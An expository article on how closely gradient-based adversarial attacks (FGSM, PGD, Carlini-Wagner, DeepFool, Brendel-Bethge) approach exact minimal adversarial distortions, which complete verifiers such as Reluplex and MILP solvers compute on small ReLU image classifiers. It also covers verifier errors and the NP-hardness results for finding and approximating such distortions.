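# How close gradient attacks get to exact minimal adversarial distortions on small networks

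## What a minimal adversarial distortion is and how attacks estimate it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it a different label. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint to see. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" next to a near-identical copy that it labels "turtle". The minimal adversarial distortion of an image is the size of the smallest alteration that changes its label. It is a natural measure of how robust the classifier is at that image, but nobody can compute it in reasonable time for networks of practical size. Researchers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example close to the original image, and report the distance between the two.

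The distance an attack finds can be larger than the true minimum, and normally there is no way to tell by how much. But on small networks, a program called a complete verifier can often compute the true minimum, and subtracting it from the attack's distance gives the attack's error.

### The distance

An image enters the network as a list of numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, one brightness value per pixel (three per pixel for colour), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $x'$ is the altered image and $\delta=x'-x$ the alteration, three norms are in common use for its size:

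$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The choice of norm can change which of two distortions counts as smaller. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1, an $L_2$ size of 2.8 and an $L_1$ size of 78.4. Turning one pixel from black to white has a size of 1 under all three norms. The uniform brightening is therefore the smaller change under $L_\infty$ but the larger one under $L_1$ and $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use such norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but concede that no distance metric captures human perception perfectly.

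An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label to any other label, while a targeted attack must reach a specific label the attacker has chosen. With ten classes, each image has nine targeted problems, and the untargeted minimum is the smallest of the nine targeted minima. The average targeted distance is therefore usually larger than the average untargeted distance on the same images, even when all the distances are exact.

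Write $f(x)$ for the label the network gives to $x$. The exact minimal distance is the solution of a constrained minimization:

$$d_p^*(x)=\min_{x'\in[0,1]^n}\|x'-x\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

For a targeted problem with target $t$, the constraint becomes $f(x')=t$. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call the untargeted quantity the decision boundary distance, because the nearest adversarial example lies at the border of the region where the network keeps its original label. "Exact" here means proved minimal up to a stated numerical tolerance. Some papers use the image's true label in place of $f(x)$, so an image that the network already misclassifies has distance zero, which lowers the average.

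Any successful attack gives an upper bound on $d_p^*(x)$, because the image $x'$ it returns satisfies the constraint and $d_p^*(x)$ is the minimum distance over all images that do. Anyone can verify the bound by feeding $x'$ to the network, checking the label and measuring the distance. The attack distance is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation the attack found.

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because it has tried only a tiny number of the possible alterations. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) lists some ordinary reasons for failure: badly chosen settings, too few steps, or a network whose gradients give the attack no usable direction. One of the paper's test models uses a defence called defensive distillation. Its claimed accuracy was 99.06% on handwritten digits with up to 112 altered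 pixels, but better attacks lowered this to 3.6% in the best outside evaluation.

The same asymmetry affects robust accuracy, a more familiar measure of robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack when the size of the perturbation is limited to a budget ε. These are the images whose minimal distance exceeds ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) writes robust accuracy this way, using attack distances in place of the unknown exact ones. Attack distances that are too large make the robust accuracy too high.

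### The networks and the images

Exact distances are available mainly for ReLU networks. A ReLU network consists of additions, multiplications by constants and the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, so the full network is piecewise linear. It outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

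The images come from two standard datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives the 784 numbers above. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship, frog and truck. Images in both datasets are tiny by current standards, which keeps the exact computation feasible.

### How five attacks search

All five attacks below use full access to the network to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel affects the network's scores.

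The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is large when the network does badly on the correct label $y$. FGSM moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the image, no other change within an $L_\infty$ budget of ε could raise it more. The method is based on the argument that networks are close to linear, but they aren't linear enough for one step to find the nearest adversarial example. On one MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found FGSM perturbations five times as large as those of their own attack. That comparison puts FGSM at a slight disadvantage, since it measures an $L_\infty$ method in $L_2$ and uses one ε for the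 whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of it.

The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) replace the single step with many small ones of size α. After each step they pull the image back into the permitted region:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y))\big).$$

Under $L_\infty$, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Papers often use the two names interchangeably. When they distinguish them, PGD is the version that starts from a random point within the budget, often with several restarts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They found that repeated runs on one image end at similar loss values, but acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

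The Carlini-Wagner attack puts the distance into the objective itself. Gradient descent cannot work directly with the constraint that the label be $t$, because a label jumps from one value to another without any slope in between. Carlini and Wagner replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|\delta\|_p+c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,0\Big),$$

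where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The penalty $g$ falls to zero once the target's logit has caught up with all the others. The constant $c$ is a kind of exchange rate between distance and misclassification. If it is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone and the attack fails. If it is too large, the first steps chase misclassification by the steepest route and ignore the distance, so the attack succeeds farther away than necessary. In their MNIST experiment the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with worse distances. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works, in their tests with 20 rounds of 10,000 descent steps each. They report that this choice lands within 5% of optimal 70% of the time, but "optimal" there means the best result over all values of $c$. The true minimum could be lower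 still. For $L_\infty$ the attack needs a modification, since the gradient of the maximum involves only the most altered pixel. It penalizes every pixel change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold for as long as it succeeds.

DeepFool starts from the one case with an easy exact answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, the label depends on the sign of $f$. The nearest point on the boundary is the perpendicular projection, and the shortest perturbation is

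$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With ten classes, it compares nine boundaries at each step. An $L_\infty$ variant computes the distance to each boundary using $\|w\|_1$ instead of $\|w\|_2$, where $w$ is the boundary's normal vector, and changes every pixel by the same amount. The method is fast but greedy. It doesn't check whether another direction would have led to a shorter perturbation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that it need not reach the optimum. They also lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary, which is harmless in everyday use but not negligible when the total error under study is a few percent.

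The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network labels differently from the original, such as the closest sample from another class. It runs a binary search of at most ten steps along the straight line between the two images to find the decision boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate the boundary's local direction and solves a small optimization problem to find the step that brings the image closest to the original while staying on the estimated boundary, within the valid pixel range and within a limited step length. The main appeal of this approach is that gradients tend to be informative at the boundary.

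On an MNIST network hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images), Brendel and colleagues report a median $L_2$ distance of 1.15 for their attack and 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, for which they tried 96 settings. Since 1.15 is only an upper bound on the true median, the Carlini-Wagner median was at least 2.8 times the true one. Comparing two attacks therefore gives a lower bound on the error of the worse one, but an upper bound on either attack's error requires the exact distance.

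No single attack gives the smallest distance on every image, so a common remedy is an attack pool, which runs several attacks on the same image and keeps the smallest result.

### Getting a distance out of a fixed-budget attack

FGSM, BIM and PGD each need a perturbation budget ε set in advance, while the other three look for a small perturbation directly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, makes the two kinds comparable by searching over ε for the fixed-budget attacks. For $L_\infty$ the search starts at ε = 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. It doubles ε when the attack fails and halves it when the attack succeeds, until it has one budget that fails and a larger one that works. It then uses the rest of its ten runs to repeatedly try the midpoint.

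Suppose PGD fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. Each of the six remaining runs halves the gap between 4/255 and 8/255, reducing it to a sixteenth of a brightness level. Marro and Lombardi use a similar procedure in which they first let ε decay and then run a binary search.

Only the upper end of the search interval is sound, because PGD has found an adversarial example within that budget. The lower end is just a budget at which PGD failed. If an adversarial example exists at 3/255 and PGD misses it at 4/255, the search moves upward and never returns below 4/255, however finely it then divides the interval. If a complete verifier replaced PGD, both ends would be sound and the same search would converge to the exact minimal distance. Newer attacks can avoid the repeated runs. Scionis and colleagues adapt PGD so that the budget shrinks after each success and grows after each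 failure within one run, but the result is still only an upper bound.

The distance an attack finds depends on its implementation and settings as well as its algorithm. Some implementations return the last image they reached, even if they passed a closer adversarial example on the way, and Marro and Lombardi had to modify five attacks to prevent this. Cinà and colleagues score attacks from 0 to 100, where 100 means matching the best distances that any attack in the benchmark found. One self-tuning version of PGD scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 under $L_1$ in its original code and about 26 in another library. That library defaulted to five random starts instead of the original's one, and the extra starts used up the allowed computation before the search reached small perturbation budgets.

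### Two ways to average the error

For a single input, the overestimate is

$$\text{overestimate}=\frac{\text{attack distance}-\text{exact minimal distance}}{\text{exact minimal distance}}\times 100\%.$$

If the exact minimal distance is 0.040 and an attack finds a distance of 0.050, the attack overestimates the exact distance by 25%. Dividing the difference by the attack distance instead would give 20%, so "the attack is 25% too high" and "the true minimum is 20% lower" can describe the same image.

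Averaging over many inputs is where more serious confusion comes in. Here are two made-up inputs:

| | Exact minimal distance | Attack distance | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.010 | 0.020 | 100% |
| Input B | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0% |
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.060 | 50% |

The mean of the per-input percentages is 50%. But the mean attack distance, 0.060, is only 9.1% above the mean exact distance, 0.055. Both figures are correct. To see where the difference comes from, write $a_i$ for the attack distance and $d_i$ for the exact distance of input $i$:

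$$\frac{\sum_i a_i-\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i}=\sum_i\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\cdot\frac{a_i-d_i}{d_i}.$$

Comparing the means is equivalent to averaging the percentage overestimates with weights proportional to the exact distances. Input A's distance is a tenth of B's, so A gets a tenth of the weight, and the attack's large percentage error on A barely affects the result. The mean of the percentages counts every input equally, which suits the question of how wrong the attack is on a random image. It is also less stable, since a single image very close to the boundary can produce an enormous percentage from a tiny absolute error.

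Published studies do not all average the gap between attack and exact distances in the same way. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports both the mean distances and the average of the individual percentage gaps. In its smallest group of solved cases, which has six, the mean distances differ by about 12%, while the average percentage gap is 34.9%. Marro and Lombardi report the percentage by which the mean attack distance exceeds the mean exact distance, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

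## How solvers compute the exact minimum

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, a complete verifier can prove that no adversarial example lies within a given budget, which a failed attack cannot prove. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, finding the nearest adversarial example with that on-off pattern under $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ is a linear program (a linear objective under linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly. Solving one linear program per pattern and keeping the smallest distance gives the exact minimum. But a network with only 72 ReLUs has up to $2^{72}$ patterns, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so a practical solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

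### An example with one ReLU

With one ReLU there are only two patterns, and the whole computation fits on a few lines. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 instead of an image, and the starting point is $x=0.5$. The margin, meaning the lead of the current label over the only other label, is

$$m(x)=1-2.5\,(x-0.5)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.45-x).$$

The label changes when $m$ reaches 0. At the starting point the margin is 1.

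If the unit is off, $x$ is at least 0.45 and the last term is zero. Setting $1-2.5(x-0.5)=0$ gives $x=0.9$, at a distance of 0.4. If the unit is on, $x$ is below 0.45 and the margin simplifies to $7.5x-2.25$, which reaches zero at $x=0.3$, at a distance of 0.2. Each solution falls within the range of $x$ for its case, so both are valid, and the exact minimal distance is the smaller one, 0.2.

An attack that follows the slope from the starting point misses the nearer solution. To the left of 0.5, the margin rises to 1.125 at $x=0.45$ before falling, so the attack goes right and ends at 0.9.

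### Reluplex and the binary search

Carlini and colleagues computed their minima with Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues had built for ReLU networks. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the network, the target label and a maximum distance δ from the original image. Reluplex either returns an image that meets all of them, which is an adversarial example, or proves that no such image exists.

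Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs. It first allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs to a unit fail. Many units never need the split, so Reluplex avoids checking most of the on/off patterns.

Each query returns only yes or no, so finding the minimum takes a binary search like the one for PGD, but with both ends of the interval proved. The lower end, δ_min, starts at 0, and the upper end, δ_max, starts at the distance found by a Carlini-Wagner attack. Each step queries the midpoint, then lowers δ_max to it if the answer is yes or raises δ_min to it if the answer is no. When the two ends are less than 0.001 apart, the search returns δ_max and the corresponding adversarial example.

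In the one-ReLU example, if an attack ends at $x=0.9$, the search starts with δ_max = 0.4. The first query, at 0.2, finds an adversarial example at $x=0.3$. The next eight queries, at 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, find none. The search then returns 0.2, with a proof that no adversarial example lies within 0.1992 of the input.

Reluplex queries are slow, so Carlini and colleagues start from the distance an attack finds instead of an arbitrary large one. From a starting distance of 0.04, six rounds bring the gap below 0.001. From 7.5, a plausible starting distance under $L_1$, the same precision takes thirteen rounds.

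The $L_1$ norm raised another difficulty. The existing Reluplex program handled only $L_\infty$ distances, and its only non-linear operation was the ReLU. Carlini and colleagues got around this by writing the absolute value as a ReLU:

$$|x|=\max(x,-x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-x.$$

For $x=3$ this gives $6-3=3$, and for $x=-3$ it gives $0+3=3$. The $L_1$ distance is a sum of absolute values, so the program could handle it without code changes. But the encoding adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image, to a network with fewer than 100, so the $L_1$ searches tended to take longer.

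### Putting the distance into the objective

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) minimize the distance directly, so one run of the solver replaces the series of queries and returns the minimum. They use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is linear programming with some variables required to be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent the on-off states.

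Take one ReLU with input $s$ and output $y$, and suppose that $s$ always lies between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the unit can be on or off within the region searched, and it counts as unstable. Each unstable unit gets one binary variable $a$ and four linear constraints:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge s,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le s-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

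Setting $a=0$ turns the third constraint into $y\le 0$. Together with $y\ge 0$, this forces $y=0$. The second constraint then requires $s\le 0$, so the unit is off. The fourth becomes $0\le s-l$, which always holds because $l$ is a lower bound. Setting $a=1$ turns the fourth constraint into $y\le s$, which together with $y\ge s$ forces $y=s$. Since $y\ge 0$, the input $s$ can't be negative, and the unit is on. The third constraint becomes $y\le u$, which also always holds. So the four constraints allow exactly the input-output pairs of a ReLU.

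The rest of the network is already linear. For a targeted problem, the label condition adds one more linear constraint, which requires the target's logit to be at least as large as the original label's. A tie counts as success because these solvers cannot enforce a strict inequality. For an untargeted problem, one can solve for every target and keep the smallest distance, or use additional binary variables to encode the largest logit among the other labels.

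The objective depends on the norm. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$:

| Norm | Minimize | Additional constraints for every pixel $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\ge x'_j-x_j$ and $\varepsilon\ge x_j-x'_j$ |
| $L_1$ | $\sum_j\delta_j$ | $\delta_j\ge x'_j-x_j$ and $\delta_j\ge x_j-x'_j$ |
| $L_2$ | $\sum_j(x'_j-x_j)^2$ | none |

For $L_1$, each $\delta_j$ must be at least the absolute change in its pixel, and minimizing the sum makes the two equal, so the absolute values need no binary variables. The same inequalities would in principle work in a Reluplex query too. If some $\delta_j$ that satisfy them add up to no more than the budget, then so do the absolute values, and the 784 extra ReLUs become unnecessary. The $L_2$ objective is quadratic, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program instead of an MILP and needs a solver that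 handles those. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives as a rule of thumb that MILPs are significantly easier to solve.

### How the solver avoids most of the patterns

An MILP solver first relaxes the problem by letting every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns it into an ordinary linear program. Every solution allowed in the original problem is also allowed in the linear program, so the linear program's minimum is a lower bound on the exact minimal distance.

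That lower bound may be zero, which makes it useless. In the one-ReLU example, with $x$ anywhere between 0 and 1, the unit's input $0.45-x$ lies between $l=-0.55$ and $u=0.45$. At the starting point the unit is off, so its true output is 0. But with $a=0.5$ the four constraints allow an output of up to 0.225, which would make the margin $1-2.25=-1.25$. The relaxed problem therefore has an "adversarial example" at distance zero.

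So the solver branches, solving one linear program with $a=0$ and one with $a=1$. It gets 0.4 and 0.2, as in the calculation by hand. In a larger network, each branch fixes one more unit and leaves the others relaxed. The minimum in a branch is a lower bound for every pattern in that branch. If the bound is larger than the distance of an adversarial example already found, the solver can discard the branch, which may contain billions of patterns.

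How often this happens depends on how closely the relaxed problem resembles the real one. Justin and colleagues note that this resemblance often predicts the difficulty of a mixed-integer problem better than its number of variables or constraints. For a ReLU network, the resemblance depends largely on the bounds $l$ and $u$.

### Tightening the bounds

Suppose that in the example the solver only has to decide whether an adversarial example exists within 0.1. Then $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's input lies between $-0.15$ and 0.05. With these bounds the relaxed margin never falls below 0.75, so the relaxation alone proves that there is no adversarial example, and the solver doesn't have to branch.

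Within 0.04, the unit's input lies between $-0.09$ and $-0.01$, so the unit is off throughout the region. A unit that is always off or always on is called stable. It needs no binary variable, because the single equation $y=0$ (or $y=s$, if the unit is always on) describes it completely.

Tighter bounds take longer to compute, and Tjeng and colleagues use two methods to get them. The faster one, interval arithmetic, takes the range of each input to a unit and adds up the worst cases. For the lower bound, it uses the low end of the range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. This is exact in the first layer, because pixels can vary independently, but in later layers the ranges can be much too wide. If two units both output $x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range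 from $-1$ to 1. The second method is slower but gives tighter bounds. It solves a linear program for each bound, using the relaxed version of all the earlier layers.

Progressive bound tightening first uses interval arithmetic to bound each unit. It then solves linear programs only for the units that interval arithmetic has not proved stable, since tighter bounds on the stable units would not help.

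Tjeng and colleagues tested what each part of their method contributes by removing one part at a time. They used an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a fixed $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1:

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean number of linear programs in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, no interval arithmetic first | 7.8 s | 1.9 |
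| Bounds computed for all possible images, not only those within the budget | 58 s | 650 |
| One symmetric bound $M$ in place of separate $l$ and $u$ | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The 58 seconds do not include about an hour spent once on computing bounds that the program can reuse on every image. With the complete version, over 95% of the images needed no branching.

The third row matters especially for minimal distances, because a search for the minimum has no budget to limit the region. The distance found by an attack can serve as that limit. The exact minimum is never larger than the attack distance, so the bounds only need to hold within it.

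The number of unstable units also explains why network size is a poor guide to verification time. A second network had the same 4,804 ReLUs as the first but was trained on PGD examples. It averaged 546 unstable units, compared with 121 for the first, and took 136 seconds per image. A network ten times as large, with 48,064 ReLUs, had 312 unstable units and took 46 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their verifier found minimal targeted $L_\infty$ distances for MNIST digits two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, on networks with only 20 units per hidden layer. The factor is approximate because they took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper by Weng and colleagues instead of rerunning Reluplex on the same machine. Still, different hardware is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

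### Newer formulations

The four constraints are the tightest linear description of a ReLU when only the bounds on its input are known. But the input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and further constraints can use that fact to tighten the description. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts the compact four-constraint formulation with a stronger one that models the on and off states with extra variables. According to the survey, all the top tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, instead combine branching with fast bound propagation, which pushes bounds through the network layer by layer. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) speeds up verification by using linear constraints to cut away parts of the region under search. Competition problems set a fixed budget, so finding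 a minimal distance with such a tool still requires the binary search.

In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite MILP formulations and kept the versions that a commercial solver finished fastest. On one test problem, finding the minimal targeted $L_1$ distance, the average solving time (a type of geometric mean) fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds, and the number of instances solved within ten minutes rose from 71 to 86 out of 100. The networks had 40 inputs, 160 hidden units and 20 labels, making them much smaller than networks that classify MNIST images.

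The improvement is probably less novel than it appears from the numbers. The "standard" formulation that Yuan and colleagues started from uses one symmetric bound $M$ per unit, and the evolved one uses separate lower and upper bounds. Tjeng and colleagues already used separate bounds in 2017, and removing them slowed their method more than any other change they tested. The evolved formulation also splits each pixel change into an upward and a downward part, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. It is therefore unclear how much faster the evolved formulation would be than the actual 2017 one.

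### What "exact" leaves open

The binary search of Carlini and colleagues stops when its upper and lower bounds are 0.001 apart and returns the upper one, so the minimum it reports can be up to 0.001 too large. For a distance of 0.04 that is an error of 2.5%, which is not negligible when the attack's own error may be ten or twenty percent. It also makes the attack look slightly better than it is: if the attack found 0.050 and the true minimum is 0.040, a reported minimum of 0.041 reduces the apparent overestimate from 25% to 22%. Under $L_1$, where distances are several units, the same tolerance hardly matters.

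MILP solvers also have tolerances, and typically accept $a$ as 0 or 1 if it is within about 0.00001 of either value. If the bound $u$ is a loose 1,000, the constraint $y\le u\,a$ then lets a unit that should be off output as much as 0.01. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to compute.

An instance counts as solved if the solver proves the minimum before its time limit. Otherwise, the solver has only an interval containing the minimum. The upper end is the distance to the best adversarial example found so far, and the lower end is the distance within which the solver has ruled out any. When Reluplex ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues used the last δ_max, which is a valid upper bound and often tighter than the attack's, but nobody has proved it minimal. The share of unsolved instances varies widely between experiments.

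A solver can finish and still return the wrong minimum if its bounds are wrong. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the four constraints reproduce a ReLU exactly if the bounds $l$ and $u$ are valid. If a faulty program computes $u=0.1$ for the unit's input in the one-ReLU example, where the correct value is 0.45, the constraints exclude every $x$ below 0.35, including the solution at 0.3. The solver then returns 0.4 as the proven minimum, twice the true value. The attack that moved right also found 0.4, so it would appear to have no error.

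Rounding is another source of error. Solvers and networks both run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the function the solver analyses may differ slightly from the network that runs on the computer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gives a method that takes a trained network and efficiently finds adversarial inputs where a complete verifier had certified that none exist. On an ordinary network, rounding probably moves the decision boundary only a little. This can flip a yes-or-no answer when the budget is very close to the minimum distance, but it should barely change the measured distance.

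Until recently it was hard to measure how often verifiers give wrong answers, because no one knew the right answers to most test problems. When verifiers disagree in VNN-COMP, the organizers settle it by majority vote. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) introduces 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction, and tests five leading verifiers on them.

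In one group of 14 problems, the ReLUs come in pairs whose inputs add up to a positive constant, so at least one unit of each pair is always on. A short calculation then proves that the label can't change. A relaxation that treats the units separately allows both to be off. The verifier PyRAT proved all 14 within the ten-minute limit, while Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved two.

Another 31 problems are more directly relevant to minimal distances. Troxell and colleagues computed the exact $L_\infty$ distance for small ReLU networks by MILP, then set the budget to between 50% and more than 99.9% of that distance. The five verifiers each proved between 19 and 27 of these problems. A binary search has to make this kind of query in its last rounds, when the midpoint is close to the true minimum.

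Since all 225 problems are robust, any adversarial example a verifier reports is false. Marabou reported five, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while PyRAT and α,β-CROWN reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors mainly to numerical tolerances. Setting the budget to 99.9% of the exact distance was enough to trigger them in several verifiers. For these problems, the exact distance comes from an MILP solver, so it is only as accurate as that solver's arithmetic. The answers for the paired ReLUs have an independent proof. Errors like these have almost no effect on a study of attack distances. A false adversarial example at 99.9% of a distance of 0.04 shifts the result by 0.00004, far less than the 0.001 at which Carlini and colleagues stop their search. It is also easy to catch by running the network on it.

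Wrongly reporting that no adversarial example exists is a more serious error, because there is no example to check. Troxell and colleagues also found a case of this. They set the budget above the exact distance, so an adversarial example had to exist, but a popular open-source verifier, which they do not name, sometimes reported that the network was robust. A network is robust only if none of the rival labels can win. A preliminary step in the program apparently checked the rivals in turn and returned only the result for the last one, even if an earlier one could win. The developers have since fixed the bug.

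In a binary search, an error like that raises δ_min above the true minimum, and no later query can lower it. The reported minimum is then too large, by as much as the full attack distance, and the attack looks better than it is. Rerunning the same attack won't reveal the mistake, because the search started from that attack's distance and could only move down. A different attack might reveal it by finding a genuine adversarial example that is closer than the reported minimum by more than the tolerance, which would prove the solver wrong.

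## What theory says about the gap: hardness and local minima

A gradient attack takes a fixed number of steps, each needing little more computation than running the network, while a complete verifier may have to check exponentially many on/off patterns of the ReLUs. If attacks always found the exact minimal distance, the verifier would be unnecessary. But if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed though unproved, no fast attack can find that distance on every ReLU network. The geometry of these networks explains how an attack can miss the minimum on a particular image.

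### Deciding whether an adversarial example exists

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. P ≠ NP means that no such algorithm exists. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) makes every bracket true.

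Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute "or":

$$\mathrm{or}(q_1,q_2,q_3)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

The network computes "not $q$" as $1-q$, and the sum of the $k$ bracketed clauses reaches $k$ only if all of them are true. So the network can output $k$ if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether a network can reach a given output would therefore also decide quickly whether a formula has a solution.

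The proof has a gap. Its inputs are real numbers, so it has to exclude values like 0.5, and it tries to do this by requiring $\max(0,\tau-x)+\max(0,x-1+\tau)$ to lie between 0 and a small number τ. But this expression is 0 at $x=0.5$, so the requirement allows that value. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out flaws in both halves of the proof and repair them, so the result stands. They also show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for hardness. The problem remains hard in the worst case even when the perturbation budget is small, because *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for such networks on any input region that contains an open set, however small.

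Marro and Lombardi prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier gives a different label to some image within distance ε of a given image. Their theorem covers untargeted $L_\infty$ attacks, with corollaries for targeted attacks and other norms. In the proof, every pixel of the starting image is 0.5 and ε is also 0.5, so the attack can choose any image. A pixel above 0.5 stands for "true" and any other for "false". The network gives the starting image label 0. It gives any other image label 1 if its truth values satisfy a Boolean formula, and label 0 otherwise. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

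Unless P = NP, every deterministic polynomial-time attack therefore misses an existing adversarial example on some network. Random restarts don't remove this limit, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

### Approximating the distance

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even approximating the minimal $L_1$ distortion is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ of the minimum, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 4,804 neurons that factor is about 8.4, an overestimate of 740%. The theorem is about growth as $n$ increases, so this number only indicates the scale.

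The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to find the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. For example, given the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, the first two cover all six elements. A greedy algorithm picks the largest set first, then needs both of the others to cover 3 and 6, so it uses three sets.

Weng and colleagues encode set cover as a network with one input per set, starting from the all-zeros input. Raising an input to 1 selects that set and adds 1 to the $L_1$ distance. Part of the network checks whether the selected sets contain each element, and the label changes only when they cover every element. In their example, the minimal distance is 2, and the greedy solution is a valid adversarial example at distance 3, a 50% overestimate. Complexity theorists had already shown that set cover is hard to approximate within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln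 n$, and the construction extends this hardness to minimal adversarial distances.

Inputs can also take fractional values, which can shorten the distance. With $d$ sets, the final construction limits this reduction to at most a fraction $1/d$ by treating a set as selected only if its input exceeds $1-1/d$. The constant 0.99 applies when $n$ is the number of elements, as in the proof. The network also has neurons for the sets and for computing maxima and minima, so the constant may be lower when the factor is expressed in terms of neurons. The factor still grows logarithmically if the number of sets is at most polynomial in the number of elements.

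### Constructed networks and trained ones

One family of difficult networks is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, so these results don't predict an attack's error on a trained network. Marro and Lombardi say that they choose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings. The hardness lemma in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) likewise states only that some choice of weights makes the worst perturbation hard to find.

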